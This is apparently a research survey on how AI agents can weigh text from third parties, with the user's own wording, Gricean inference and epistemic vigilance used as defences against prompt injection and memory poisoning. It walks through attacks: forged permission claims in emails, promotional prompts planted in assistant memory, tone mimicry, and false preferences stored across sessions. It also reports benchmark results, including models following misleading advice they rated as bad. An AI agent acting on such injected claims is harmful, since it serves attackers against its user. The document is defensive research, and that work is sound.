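$$a^{r*} = \arg\min_{a^r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat Q_\pi(s, a^h, a^r)\big].$$

In one test, a player in a grid world asks for a red key when she needs two to reach her gem, and the assistant fetches both. In another, she asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. The assistant is unsure which gem she wants, so it opens the door that leads to both likely gems. In a simulated household, a person sets out three plates and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that she needs three of each.

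Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with simpler methods and with 100 human participants on 30 grid puzzles. In the table, precision is the share of chosen help that was correct, and recall is the share of correct help that was chosen.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
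| Same model, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Same model, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal instruction follower | not measured | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

On 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 using words alone and 0.25 using actions alone. Most of the advantage evidently comes from combining the two.

The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current models. GPT-4V is several generations old, and it saw only the last frame of each puzzle's animation and no worked examples. CLIPS had the exact rules of the game and a complete list of goals, which had only four entries in the grid world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal stops working when there are too many. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*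 (2025), describes a related planner that handles hundreds of goals, but nobody has a complete list of what a person might want done with her inbox.

### Hidden goals and Gricean norms

The Rational Speech Act model separates the literal meaning of a request from what the listener infers. Language models usually learn both together from data, and *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on how well they make such inferences. Two projects from 2025 tried to make the inference an explicit step.

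*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) uses HandMeThat, a benchmark in which a simulated person does part of a household chore and then asks a robot for help, often vaguely. Level 1 requests are unambiguous. At level 2, the robot must infer the person's goal from what she has already done. At level 3, it must also consider her wording. For example, if there are books all over the room but only one coat, which is on the sofa, and she asks for "that from the sofa", she probably doesn't mean the coat, because she wouldn't have needed to mention the sofa to identify it. At level 4, her actions and wording are not enough to determine what she wants.

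The FISER method predicts the task the person has in mind before planning the robot's actions. A small network of about five million parameters, trained this way, succeeded in 64.5% of tasks on average, compared with about 52% for a version that skipped the prediction step.

| Success rate (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Small network with FISER | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
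| GPT-4 Turbo, no special prompting | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to follow FISER | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |

The small network beat people on the two hardest levels, probably because it had learned what this benchmark's simulated humans tend to want. That knowledge gives it a better prior rather than a better understanding of language, and would help little with a different group of users.

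In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) ran the FISER prompts on GPT-5, which is no longer a recent model. It succeeded in 81% of level 1 tasks but only 18%, 8% and 7% at the other levels. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the sample of tasks and the worked examples in the prompts were different. Both sets of results still show a steep drop after level 1, when the model has to work out what a person means instead of doing what she plainly asks.

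They also gave the models an AI-written narrative and AI-generated pictures of each step, all made from the original text. This made no significant difference. GPT-5 succeeded 29.1% of the time with the additions and 28.7% with FISER. An agent gains no new evidence about its user by writing itself a fuller account of her situation.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, put Grice's maxims in the prompt of a GPT-4 agent. Before acting, the agent decided whether an instruction broke one of the maxims. It filled in the missing detail if the instruction was incomplete, and asked for clarification if it was ambiguous, impossible or irrelevant. On 55 instructions in 25 of the CLIPS grids, the agent with the maxims chose 95.3% of the correct actions, compared with 74.7% for an agent without them.

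The agent recognised all six irrelevant instructions and did not mark any relevant ones as irrelevant. This is only limited evidence that it could defend against injection, because an injected instruction can be relevant to the user's task, as a request to acknowledge a contract is to a user's contract emails. One of the paper's examples of an irrelevant instruction is "Can you dance?" The first author also scored the results, and some of the measures required judgement.

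### What the user's phrasing counts against

An agent can use pragmatic inference to defend against planted text without having to find an instruction in it. In the contract-email example, the sender claims that the user has agreed to let the agent reply. If the user had agreed, she would have had good reason to mention replies when she asked for the summary, so her silence is some evidence against the sender's claim.

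The probability is 14% before the user speaks. Her short request lowers it to 5%, and the sentence in an honest-sounding colleague's email, with its likelihood ratio of 3, raises it back to about 14%. If the agent knows she is a careful speaker, with $\alpha = 4$, the same email raises the probability only to about 3%. An agent that has learned how its user phrases things is therefore harder to fool, at least when she usually says what she wants.

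Her actions can be evidence in the same way. If she has spent the morning answering contract emails herself, she is less likely to intend for the agent to answer them.

An agent that reasoned this way would avoid many of the errors Llama-3.3-70B made in the paired-email experiment, where it often replied even though the user had asked only for reading tasks. On a Gricean account, the model did not account for the fact that a user who wanted replies would probably have asked for them.

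The defence is weaker when the user had no reason to be specific. She may have forgotten the agreement, or made it after she gave the instruction. If she had told the agent to "deal with" her contract emails, the fact that she didn't mention replies would be weak evidence at best. A user's wording also cannot help the travel-refund agent tell a forged approval note from a real one.

### When the agent reads a stranger charitably

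The same model gives a very different result when the agent applies it to the sender. His sentence is literally true only if the user agreed, so the literal listener assigns zero probability to her not having agreed. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's speaker never says the sentence when it is false. A pragmatic listener who hears it therefore becomes certain that she agreed, whether the prior was 5% or one in a million.

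Assuming a sloppier speaker (a lower $\alpha$) doesn't help. Scontras and colleagues note that $\alpha$ affects how well the speaker chooses among true sentences, but not whether the sentences are true. The likelihood ratio was 20 in the original example, when the agent mistook the email for the user's own words, but here it is infinite.

Given the losses in the earlier table of summaries, drafts and replies, an agent that minimises expected loss, as CLIPS does, would write only a summary at 14%, save a draft at 51%, and send the reply at 100%.

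Designers can relax the model's assumptions by letting a sentence be partly true, or by allowing for speakers who are badly informed or have other motives. But the basic version cannot work without the assumption of cooperation. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes the framework as grounded in a "cooperative-rationalist conception of communication".

An attacker can convey a falsehood without stating it. Suppose the sender thanks the user for an arrangement under which her agent confirms receipt. He takes the arrangement for granted, and a charitable reader assumes it exists to make sense of the thanks. Linguists call this accommodation. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) defines it as hearers adjusting what they take to be true to match what the speaker presupposes, even if the presupposition is false. In its experiment, models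 had trouble rejecting blatantly false political claims that people would be expected to reject. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, also found that models often failed to notice or correct the false assumptions behind 585 questions about cancer. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, use accommodation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

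In the political and medical tests, the question the model had to answer contained the false assumption. A model might be more sceptical of a false assumption in a third party's email, so these results suggest a vulnerability to injection but don't measure it.

Text can also mislead through what it emphasises. In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) had language models read mystery stories that contained enough evidence to solve the case but were written to draw attention away from it. The models had to pick out the important sentences and name the people involved. On one story, they named the same wrong set of people in 31 of 37 usable runs. Models chose a sentence that cast suspicion on a character as a clue 25 times, but never chose the neighbouring sentence that cleared that character. This was a pilot with only two stories and no results from human readers, whom mystery writers also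 try to fool.

Pragmatic inference is still useful on strangers' messages, because an agent can understand what a speaker means without believing it. In Grice's account, the listener concludes that the speaker has implied something, not that it is true. An agent could work out that the sender wants it to believe there is an agreement, and still doubt that there is one. The basic Rational Speech Act model blurs this distinction because it uses a single variable for both what the speaker means and the actual state of the world.

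The structure of CLIPS suggests how a designer could separate what the user says from everything else the agent observes. The probability of the user's words, $P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$, depends on her plan, while the probability of other events, $P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, does not. If the agent treats the arrival of an email as an event in the world, the probability of that event is the same for every goal, so the sender's claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the agent mistakes the email for something the user said, the claim counts as much as her own words. This was the most common mistake Claude Sonnet 4.6 made in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks.

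Even with the email in the right place, a sender who invents an urgent deadline could change the agent's estimate of each action's cost. An honest colleague who reports a real agreement would also get a likelihood ratio of 1. CLIPS assumes a two-player game, so it can't give more weight to the word of a reliable third person.

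## Can an agent weigh a message by who wrote it and why?

People give a colleague's report more weight than a stranger's. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that communication would not benefit people unless they could guard against misinformation. They call this capacity epistemic vigilance. For an agent, it means weighing a message by its author's reliability and motives.

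A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning she has true information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the topic and circumstances. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Hearers can also check what a message says against what they already believe. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that he is a doctor, because medical training takes too long for a 22-year-old to have finished it. An agent makes the same kind of check when it compares a claimed permission with a request that didn't mention replies.

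Vigilance leaves room for trust. Sperber and colleagues call it "the opposite of blind trust" and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move confidently among strangers because everyone watches where the others are going. Like Grice, they separate understanding a message from accepting it. A hearer interprets a remark as if he were going to accept it, but accepts it only if he finds no reason for doubt. Some experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggested that people automatically believe what they hear and correct it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the statements Gilbert used, such as made-up definitions of Hopi words, did not interest the people who read them. Automatic acceptance disappeared in later experiments where it mattered to readers that a statement was false.

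### How sure is the agent about the author?

The first calculation for the contract emails assumed that the agent knew who wrote the claim that the user wants replies sent, but often it can't be sure. The claim might be in a forwarded message that appears to quote the user, or come from an account that someone else could have broken into.

Suppose the user would write the claim with probability 0.40 if she wants replies sent and 0.02 if she does not. A stranger who wants a reply would write it with probability 0.40 either way. Let $q$ be the probability that she is the author, judged before the agent considers what the message says. The likelihood ratio is then

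$$\frac{0.40}{0.02\,q + 0.40\,(1-q)}.$$

Starting from the 5% prior, the agent should end with these beliefs:

| Chance that the user wrote the claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief that she wants replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 27% |
| 99% | 16.8 | 47% |
| 100% | 20 | 51% |

Raising the agent's confidence that the user wrote the message from 90% to 100% increases its final belief more than raising it from 0% to 90%. An agent that rounds 90% up to certainty nearly doubles its final belief, and one that is certain when it should be only 10% confident ends at 51% instead of 5.5%. Much of the damage therefore comes from overconfidence about authorship. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually errs by attributing a correspondent's claim to the user, which amounts to setting $q$, the probability that the user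 wrote the message, near 1.

The claim is also evidence of who wrote it. The user would seldom write it, because she seldom wants replies sent, while the stranger would write it 40% of the time. An agent that was 90% sure she wrote the message should therefore be only 47% sure after reading the claim. A program that identifies the author from the message's header alone will miss this.

Overconfidence about who wrote a message leads to a larger error when the attacker repeats himself. If a second message from the same account makes the same claim and the agent counts it as fresh evidence, an agent that is certain of the author raises its confidence in the claim from 51% to 95%. An agent that was initially 90% sure of the author goes only from 27% to 34%. Further messages can't take it past 35%, because an impostor using the account would have written all of them. When a stranger is at least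 as likely as the user to write such messages, the messages can't multiply the odds by more than $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the agent's initial probability that the account is the user's. If an unwanted reply does nine times the damage of a missing one, as before, the agent would have to be at least 99.4% sure of the account before messages from it alone could justify sending a reply.

### Speakers who want to persuade

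The calculation treats the stranger as someone who writes the same thing whatever the truth is. Many real senders are less extreme, since they want a particular outcome but are reluctant to lie. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, add such speakers to the Rational Speech Act model. The ordinary speaker chooses words that lead a literal listener to the true state of the world, $w$. Theirs also wants the listener to believe some favoured conclusion, $w^*$:

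$$P_S(u \mid w, w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\ln P_{L_0}(w \mid u) + \beta \ln P_{L_0}(w^* \mid u)]\big).$$

The first logarithm rewards informing the listener and the second rewards persuading them. $\beta$ sets how much persuasion matters to the speaker, and when it is zero the formula reduces to the ordinary one. A listener who suspects that $\beta$ is high should discount what the speaker says.

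The model explains why a weak argument can backfire. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may become less inclined to convict, because the juror assumes that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett and colleagues predicted that it would appear only in listeners who expect the speaker to present the strongest evidence available.

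The researchers tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One earns a reward if a judge decides that the sticks' average length is above five inches, and the other if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. The 723 participants whose data the researchers kept first said which stick from an example set each contestant would show, then acted as judge and rated the case after seeing a stick.

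In the weakest condition, the stick was only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint. Participants gave ratings on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The 485 who had expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick gave an average rating of 34.7, so the weak stick counted against the contestant who showed it. The other 238 averaged 50.1, so for them it made no difference.

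This supports the prediction, but the researchers measured people's expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Both groups did about equally well on attention checks. The persuasion model also fitted the judgements better than models without social reasoning, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

An email's author can lie, whereas contestants in the Stick Contest could not invent a stick. To allow for lies, the literal listener has to give false sentences a small weight instead of zero. Suppose the weight is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 1, and the sender can either claim that the user agreed to replies or simply ask for one. The effect of the claim then depends on $\beta$, the sender's presumed eagerness to persuade. With $\beta = 0$, the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6 and raises the listener's belief from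 5% to 26%. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is about 1.3 and the belief rises only to 6.6%. With $\beta = 2$, the claim has almost no effect.

A vague hint could even lower the agent's belief that the sender has permission. Suppose an eager sender with written permission would quote it 80% of the time and only hint at it otherwise, while one without permission would hint 60% of the time. A hint is then one third as likely to come from a sender with permission as from one without, so it lowers the belief from 5% to 1.7%. This works only if written permission is hard to forge, because a sender who can easily invent a quotation has no reason to settle for a hint.

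### Tests of language models

In the first of three experiments in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a noisy image. Each model then saw another player's estimate, either as deliberate advice or as an answer the model had secretly observed. Both models moved further towards the secretly observed answer than towards advice, as people do. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved further towards the other player's estimate in both conditions, and much further than people did.

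The second experiment used a mathematical model of vigilance by Kerem Oktar and colleagues. Its speaker chooses what to recommend according to a joint reward,

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S,$$

where $R_L$ is what the listener gains, $R_S$ is what the speaker gains, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence. In the contract emails, suppose an unwanted reply costs the user 9 and earns the sender 10. The sender benefits from recommending it, by his own reckoning, whenever $\lambda$ is below 10/19, or about 0.53. If it earns him only 1, the threshold falls to 0.1. A recommendation from someone with little to gain is therefore informative even if he cares only moderately about the user.

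Wu and colleagues gave the models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four incentives. They compared each model's opinion of the recommended option with what Oktar's formula predicted from the model's own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. GPT-4o's opinions had a correlation of 0.91 with the predictions, and three other large models scored between 0.79 and 0.88. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 0.33. When it was advising a user rather than deciding for itself, its correlation was −0.14.

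The third experiment replaced these short scenarios with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, after removing the brand names. Every correlation was below 0.2. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, raising GPT-4o's correlation from about zero to 0.31 in the best case. Even with this prompt, the formula mostly fitted short transcripts better than long ones. An inbox is more like the YouTube transcripts than the scenarios, so the high scores in the second experiment are weak evidence of how well models would judge email. The correlations also measure whether a model's judgements agree with each other, so a model that misjudged every speaker could still score well.

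*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where a wrong choice would have real consequences. The agent had to find a safe download among websites carrying malware, choose the best listing while avoiding a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an outside adviser who knew the right answer and had a hidden instruction to help or mislead the agent.

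Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. When the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they rated misleading advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice 0.54. The models could usually tell bad advice from good when asked, but often followed the bad advice anyway.

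Robinson and colleagues built a program around the agent to use this ability. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends. A second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and a third chooses an action independently. The program then updates $\lambda$, here an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, by Bayes' rule and takes the advice only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\tau$, the agent's estimated skill at the task.

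The program recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to misleading advice, twice as much as a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. But it lowered the score by 17.2 points when the advice was good. On these averages, an agent using the program performs close to one with no adviser, about 4 points worse when the adviser is hostile and 3 points better when the adviser is helpful, although the researchers say the program largely keeps the benefits of good advice.

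The settings explain much of this. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and the agent's skill is 0.7, then after one round of updating the agent follows advice only if its rated value is above about 0.89, and helpful advice averaged 0.54. A designer could lower $\tau$, but the agent would then follow more bad advice. The study also had only 24 distinct tasks, and its agents knew what they were trying to achieve. Inspecting a proposed reply won't show an agent whether its user wants it sent, though inspecting a download link can reveal signs of malware.

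Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, offer a way to distinguish vigilance from stubbornness. They had simulated users dispute answers that seven models had given, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Let $H$ be how often a model gives way when the user is right, and $F$ how often it gives way when the user is wrong. Its discrimination is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

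where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gives way 90% of the time to correct users and 50% of the time to mistaken ones has a $d'$ of 1.28. So does a model with rates of 50% and 10%. The second model is harder to fool and harder to correct, but no better at telling which users are right.

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citations that the models could not look up made five of the seven more willing to give way and four of them worse at discriminating. Stronger wording made little difference. Telling models to change an answer only on checkable grounds mostly changed how willing they were to give way, and improved discrimination in just one. The users in this study were principals disputing facts, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models treat strangers who make claims about a user's wishes.

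Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they act on. They put an estimate with impossible statistics into a workplace chat where three other sources disagreed with it. In one scenario, a survey of 2,400 customers supposedly had a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. All six models nearly always identified the flaw when shown that claim alone. In the chat, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

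Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, even with a checklist that names the exact flaws to look for, but their figures show that the checklist made two models somewhat more selective. They measured a source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it followed the source in question. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28 and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.04. Two other models gave the impossible statistics more influence than before, and a defender will rarely know in advance which flaw to list.

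Models may also start with too generous a view of people's motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models rated a whistleblower's motives as more benevolent and less malevolent than people did. The researchers traced the low malevolence ratings to a weak signal inside the models rather than to reluctance to report it, and strengthening the signal raised those ratings to the human level. The study covered only one whistleblower, but an agent that underestimates self-interest will overestimate $\lambda$ and so place too much trust in senders who have something to gain.

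### When someone else relays the user's wishes

An agent that ignored every outsider would be safe from their lies but would also miss true information. Suppose a user who is about to board a flight asks a colleague to email her agent and tell it to confirm receipt of the contracts. The colleague is an outsider, but his email is true evidence of what she wants.

The authorship calculation also works when a colleague relays the user's wishes, if $q$ is the probability that the message depends on those wishes, whether or not she typed it. Her own words are informative because she would rarely write them if they were false, and the same is true of an honest colleague's words. Relaying weakens the evidence, because she may not have told him what she wants or he may have misunderstood.

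Suppose an honest colleague would send the message with probability 0.20 if the user wants replies sent and 0.02 if she doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the agent's belief that she wants replies from 5% to 34%. If there is a one-in-five chance that the sender is an impostor, who would send the message with probability 0.40 whatever the user wants, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the belief to 12%. Under the losses used earlier for summaries, drafts and replies, the agent should write only a summary at 12%, but at 34% it should also save an unsent draft. Confirming the colleague's identity therefore lets the agent save a draft the user would probably be glad to have. An agent that ignores all messages from outsiders stays at 5% and never saves one.

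Three such messages, each with a ratio of 2.5, would raise the belief to 45% if they came from independent colleagues, but not if two of the colleagues were only repeating the third. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) accordingly treats the independence of evidence as a cue separate from the source's identity and past reliability.

Partly accounting for a message's source can be worse than ignoring the source, according to a model of how people fall for misinformation. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) gives the Rational Speech Act listener three human limits. This listener follows only $k$ layers of reasoning about the speaker, keeps only a rough version of their prior beliefs, and judges a claim by comparing it with a few examples that come easily to mind.

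Madhyastha ran simulated listeners on 5,000 political statements that fact-checkers had rated. On the 427 that reported what someone else had said or believed, a listener who ignored the attribution ($k=0$) had an average error of 0.45. A listener who noticed the attribution but did not question the speaker's motive ($k=1$) did worse, at 0.51, because it took the endorsement as a sign of truth. A listener who also asked why the speaker would say it ($k=2$) did best, at 0.34. The sentence in the contract emails is also a report of this kind, because it tells the agent what the user has agreed to. An agent that registers "the user agreed" without asking who benefits from saying so reasons like the $k=1$ listener.

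The result is tentative. Madhyastha describes the paper as work in progress, the program detected attributions only by counting words that mark them, and the errors came from simulated listeners, not people. The $k=2$ listener also did slightly worse than the others on plain statements. Changing $k$ made no overall difference because 92% of the statements were plain.

Designers also shouldn't copy the rest of this listener into an agent. When the listener distrusts a source, it moves its prior towards 50%, whereas an agent that distrusts a sender should keep the prior it had. Moving the prior may describe how a tired reader dismisses the news, but in the contract emails it would raise the agent's belief that the user wants replies, from 5% to 50%, before the agent had weighed the claim.

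### When the attacker knows how the agent discounts

Discounting messages based on how they look will stop working once attackers learn about it. Suppose 80% of honest messages and 10% of hostile ones have a modest, disinterested tone. That tone then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of honesty. If attackers start using it 80% of the time, the ratio drops to 1, and an agent that still uses the old figure will trust their modest messages more than if it had ignored tone.

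Barnett and colleagues describe a listener who doesn't know how biased a speaker is and has to infer it from what the speaker presents. A speaker who anticipates this, and loses something by looking biased, may hold back the strongest argument and offer a milder one. Including this reasoning in their model slightly improved its fit to the Stick Contest data, but they leave a proper test to future work. An attacker could likewise leave out an urgent deadline and mention the user's permission only in passing.

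An attacker can also exploit an agent's habit of checking messages against what it already knows. Sperber and colleagues point out that a speaker can win over a vigilant hearer by reminding him of things he believes and building an argument on them. An attacker who has seen the earlier correspondence could cite the right contract, name the right people and add one false sentence about permission, and the message would pass every comparison with the thread. The agent also cannot expect a liar's manner to give him away, since people, including trained professionals, are bad at detecting lies from behaviour.

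An attacker who knows how the agent discounts messages can also exploit this to make it do nothing. If the agent treats weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, a rival could send a clumsy claim of permission to make the agent doubt a real one. The agent should count a weak argument against a conclusion only if the person making it actually wants the agent to accept that conclusion.

*Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that people are honest largely because their listeners watch for deception. A colleague who misreports the user's wishes risks his reputation if caught, but a stranger with a disposable email address risks very little. An agent can keep a record of each sender's accuracy, which helps with colleagues, but a patient attacker could build a good record by sending a few true, trivial messages before sending a useful lie.

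Evidence holds up better when the sender cannot write it. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the seven models act as customer-support agents who could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. The users claimed authority, cited sources and repeated themselves, but they could not alter the system message. Five models never broke the rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, broke it, mostly when users claimed authority. An inbox agent could use a similar check to confirm that an email came from the user's colleague. The agent would still have to judge whether the colleague had understood the user correctly and whether he had anything to gain from the reply.

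## How does false evidence enter an agent's lasting memory of its user?

An agent without long-term memory starts each session with an empty context, so an email that misled it yesterday has no effect today. An agent that keeps notes can carry the mistake into later sessions. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants store the user's preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit rules she has given between conversations. Some agents save whole conversations, while others save only summaries or extracted facts. When a new task begins, the software looks up entries that seem relevant and adds them to the context.

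*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing the false claim that the user wants her outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

### A corrupted prior

The false stored preference in the contract-email example raised the prior from 5% to 30%, which multiplied the odds by about eight. It distorts the agent's judgement by the same factor in every later session where the entry is relevant, even if every new email is honest. Evidence about eight times as strong as usual would cancel the distortion, but a user who doesn't know about the entry has no reason to provide it.

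An agent can also lose track of who made a claim when it saves the claim to memory. If a correspondent claims that the user has agreed to something, the agent may note that she prefers it and later read the note as its own knowledge of her. According to Microsoft, assistants treat entries injected into memory as legitimate user preferences.

Companies already try to plant promotional claims in assistants' memories. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the company's text reached the assistant as a message from the user. Microsoft gives no success rate for these attempts. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that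 in several cases it could no longer reproduce the behaviour.

### Four readings of a contradiction

An agent can't protect its memory by refusing all changes, because people change their minds. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) imagine an agent that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, its context contains a claim that she now wants short summaries without code. This claim has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

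| Reading | Possible story | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | She has moved into management | Revise the entry |
| Temporary context | She wants brevity in daily meetings but detail in design reviews | Keep the entry and narrow it |
| Joke | She is being sarcastic after a long answer | Leave the entry alone |
| Planted claim | A stranger put the sentence in a document | Reject the claim, or hold it until something confirms it |

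An agent that always believes the latest statement gets only the first case right. An agent that accepts only what arrives through the user's chat will reject the stranger's document, but it may take the user's joke seriously, and it will miss a real change that arrives through a summary or a shared file.

### How CAPTURE decides

CAPTURE is a memory system that tries to infer which of these readings is correct. In the first step, extraction, a language model with three billion parameters reads each message, document or tool result and looks for a claim about the user's preferences. It records the claim and its direction, whether it applies everywhere or in one setting, how long it should last, how confident the model is, and which channel it came from. About seven in ten of these items contain no preference, so training also rewards the model for recording nothing in those cases.

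A second component, the gate, decides what to do with the claim. It keeps a numerical summary $h$ of the interaction history. Between events, the summary changes according to a learned equation, $dh/dt = f(h)$, so a nine-day gap affects it differently from a nine-minute gap. When a claim arrives, the gate updates the summary and assigns probabilities to six actions: keep the existing belief, add a new one, narrow the old one, revise it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user.

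The gate asks when these probabilities are spread too evenly. It measures the spread by the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

and asks if $H$ exceeds 1.24. An even split between three actions gives 1.10, so the gate decides alone. An even split between four gives 1.39, so it asks. Hossain and colleagues chose the threshold so that the user would face at most one question in every twelve interactions.

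Accepted claims go into one of three layers of memory, which fade at different rates. The confidence in an entry at time $t$ is

$$c(t) = c_0\,\sigma(h_t)\,e^{-\gamma(t-t_0)},$$

where $c_0$ is its initial confidence, $t_0$ is when evidence last confirmed it, and $\sigma(h_t)$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the gate's summary. The decay rate $\gamma$ depends on the layer. The table shows what the exponential term does by itself.

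| Kind of entry | $\gamma$ per day | Half-life | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable values | 0.01 | 69 days | 87% |
| Preferences for one project or setting | 0.1 | 7 days | 25% |
| Goals for one session | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.1% |
| Quarantined claims | 0.135 | 5 days | 15% |

The agent cannot retrieve a quarantined claim, so the claim has no influence on it. If matching evidence arrives within about two weeks, the system moves the claim into the appropriate layer. Otherwise, the system removes it. Of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended this way.

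CAPTURE requires two confident statements from the user's account in different sessions, or three in the same session, to overwrite a stable value. The limit on harmful responses is kept outside the memory, so no stored claim can relax it. CAPTURE also checks its explanations by regenerating a response without each memory it cited, and drops the citation if the response stays the same.

### Blocking attacks without ignoring the user

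Existing tests had either attacks or users whose preferences changed, so Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark with both. It has 2,400 simulated conversations of 12 to 20 turns. Some contain real changes of preference, some contain jokes, typos and weak hints, and others contain planted claims. They set aside 480 conversations from 96 simulated users for the final test. An attack counted as successful only if the false claim became retrievable from memory and then caused the agent to follow it in a response.

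| Method | Successful poisoning | Genuine updates followed | Jokes and noise stored as preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Provenance filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Recency-based memory keeps up well with genuine changes in the user because it accepts almost any update. The provenance filter, which accepts updates only from the user's channel, cuts poisoning by more than half but misses about a quarter of genuine changes. CAPTURE does better than the filter on all three measures. But the test contained only 132 genuine updates, so CAPTURE's lead of 9.4 percentage points in accepting them amounts to about 12 updates.

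The transformer in the third row is a simpler network trained on the same labelled examples. It has no separate memory layers and no equation for the time between events, yet its results are close to CAPTURE's. So most of the improvement over the simple rules seems to come from training on labelled examples of the different cases, and a smaller part from CAPTURE's design.

Removing the gate raised successful poisoning by 22.0 points, and removing the channel labels raised it by 14.0. The separate layers mainly help the agent keep up with its user. Without them, the share of genuine updates that the agent followed fell by 5.4 points. When a simulated user wanted different things in different settings, CAPTURE correctly narrowed the old belief 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that handles contradictions by replacing the old entry.

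### When the user pastes in an attacker's words

Hossain and colleagues tested the provenance filter against three routes: text in outside material, false claims in summaries, and passages the user pasted into the chat. The filter was much weaker against one of these routes than it was on average.

| Method | Outside material | Summaries | Text the user pasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 56.8% | 48.7% | 49.2% |
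| Provenance filter | 4.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
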